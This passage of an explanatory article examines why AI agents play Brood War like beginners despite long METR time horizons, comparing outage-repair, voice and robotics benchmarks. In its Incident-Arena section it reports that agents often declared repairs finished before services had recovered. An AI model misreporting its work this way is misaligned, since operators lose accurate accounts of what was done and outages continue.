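| Subagents at cross purposes | One Codex subagent plans a large army while another sends each soldier to attack alone | Yes |
| Plan begun but not carried through | Fable builds a Factory and an Academy, but no army that can stop Opus 5 | Partly |

The snake comes from Wen and colleagues, because Swerdlow's account has no clear example of a stale order.

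Whether a waiting test reveals that an agent has stopped watching depends on the harness. If the world moves only when the agent acts, the agent can't leave it unattended. It can still stop too early, but that looks like giving up. If the software calls the model at fixed intervals, the lapse may disappear. Grok, for example, built up its economy well in RTSGameBench, where the software called it every minute.

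Codex's subagents would have lacked the same information even if the game had been paused. Adding another subagent to check the plan might help less than expected. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Two checkers that each miss 10% of mistakes would both miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they always missed the same mistakes.

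Fable may have lost because it misjudged how long it could survive without more soldiers, a mistake it would also make in a paused game. Or it may have planned to train soldiers but still been thinking when it should have ordered them, in which case a pause would have saved it.

### How can a model do 27 hours of work and still play like a beginner?

The same generation of models looks far more capable on other tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours. By comparison, a game of Brood War often lasts less than half an hour.

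The 27 hours are a "time horizon", which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task that a model has a given chance of completing. The length is how long the task takes a human expert. METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, has the agent attempt each task six times, and fits a curve to the results. In simple form, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

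Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The time horizon therefore measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works or how quickly it responds. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, but it doesn't publish the agents' times because these vary so much with the set-up.

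METR's runs have a time limit and a token limit, but METR also checks whether each model had enough tokens, so it evidently doesn't want the limits to decide the result. The tasks are self-contained and mostly involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Nothing in METR's description suggests that they get harder while the agent thinks. The description predates the November results, which include longer and more open-ended tasks, but those probably don't get harder while the agent thinks either.

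An agent can think for ten minutes without losing the program it is working on, but its Brood War base may be destroyed in that time. This difference helps explain how both results can be true.

Time horizons also depend on the type of task, and a long one in programming evidently doesn't guarantee a long one elsewhere. A METR note (2026) by one of the method's main authors reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. At those ratios, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to between 16 and 41 minutes. However, the ratios come from older models, and it isn't clear that Swerdlow's agents played from pictures.

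Some of the skills that Brood War requires are also hard to test automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. No program can immediately mark such a design right or wrong, and the same is true of a decision about when to attack.

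A 50% success rate is far from reliable. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6 hours and 45 minutes, and 98% of the time on tasks of about 33 minutes. The METR note points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. These figures only illustrate the curve, because the true β may differ and METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure success rates that high.

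The 27-hour horizon is a rough estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true figure could then be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours, and even 12 hours is long for a model that loses track of a single Probe.

### Repairing a service while it fails

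Responding to a computer outage is more like playing Brood War than most programming is, because customers keep getting errors while the engineer thinks. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had agents run web applications, including an online shop, and introduced about sixty faults in an hour. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes before the software removed it. The harness called the agent every two minutes and cut it off after 110 seconds, so an agent had roughly two to six chances to repair each fault.

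The score gives equal credit for linking alerts to a fault, finding its cause and repairing it in time. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, almost entirely from the first two steps. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. In one case, Claude Code found the broken service, then tried two changes that didn't work and a third that the system rejected. It ordered the right repair about two minutes before the fault ended, but the repair took effect too late.

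As the number of faults increased, the agents wrote many more reports but did little more to fix the faults. One agent went from about 4 reports per call to 36, while no method ever averaged more than 5.3 repair actions per call. A simple rule-based program with no language model came second overall and repaired the largest share of faults.

Tian and colleagues contrast this with SREGym, where agents face one fault at a time and have repaired up to 78.5% of them. The clock explains only part of the gap, because SRE-Marathon also used two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and had about six faults active at once on average. When one of its agents faced only five faults in a shorter run, it handled 16.7% of them from start to finish, compared with none in the full test.

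*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave stronger models a full hour for each of 20 outages. Astra at xhigh, the system that went unbeaten in Brood War, did best, passing 64.3% of the time. Across all models, agents usually made their first correct change within a few minutes. In 55% of attempts, they made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those attempts passed.

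These agents failed even after finding the right repair, so capability wasn't the main problem. In about half of these failures, the agent declared the job finished before the service had recovered, for instance while a backlog was still clearing. In most of the others, it failed a safety check, often because it had changed a correct setting again. Attempts in which the agent made no further changes after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for the rest.

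Even with an hour, Astra and GPT-6 Sol ran out of time in a quarter to a third of their failures. Astra kept time well in AgentTime, where it could check a clock, but agents in Incident-Arena typically got only occasional time signals. Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum more than doubled the cost but increased the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, a difference that could be chance.

### Phone calls and coffee

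Voice agents have even less time to think, because a caller won't wait through a minute of silence. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested agents that listen and speak at the same time on 278 customer-service tasks. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. The voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise and varied accents.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, since the voice agents used different models and had to understand speech. A fairer test would give the same voice model the same recordings with no time limit for answering.

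Robotics has the same problem. The METR note puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Slow reasoning may contribute, but so may trouble seeing and handling objects.

### Would the same agents fail at work?

The best reason to expect similar failures at work is that the agent follows the same loop of looking, reasoning and acting there. Its model and harness cause much the same delay whether it is responding to a Zealot or a failing server. Slow opponents may even have hidden some of the harm from this delay in Brood War, whereas a server can keep failing while the agent reasons.

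The results also line up surprisingly well. These are the models that appear in both Brood War Bench and Incident-Arena, with all their effort settings combined where possible:

| Model | Brood War games won | Outages repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 59% |
| Claude Fable | 83% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50% at its best setting | 28% |
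| Grok | No entrant in the top ten | 26% |

Both tests rank the models in the same order, apart from the tie between Sol and Opus 5. The tests used different versions of Grok (4.6 and 4.7) and may have used different versions of Fable. Stronger models tend to do better at everything, but that can't fully explain the match, because the general index Willison quoted ranks the models differently. Both tests may reward keeping a long job on track. It is less clear that both reward speed, since an hour is plenty for most of these repairs.

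Brood War also has features that could make agents look worse than they would at work. Their training data presumably includes far more examples of server maintenance than of orders in Swerdlow's home-made interface. He mentions no practice games, and people usually lose their first few matches too. An outage has no opponent looking for weak spots, and an engineer can often gain time by switching customers to a backup system. These differences make the beginner-level play a poor guide to how well an agent would handle an outage. The delay would remain, though, and a backup system helps only if the agent switches to it in time.

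A company can also redesign the harness around the job. Keep-agent, the highest-scoring method in SRE-Marathon, used fixed rules to group the alerts and called the model only once every two minutes. It scored 41.3 with Kimi K2.5. Codex, a general-purpose coding harness, scored 8.1 with the same model and used about ten times as many tokens. Swerdlow's agents also played through general-purpose coding harnesses, so a harness built for Brood War might improve their results a lot. But the better harness didn't solve the problem of acting in time, because Keep-agent repaired only 1.7% of the faults before they ended.
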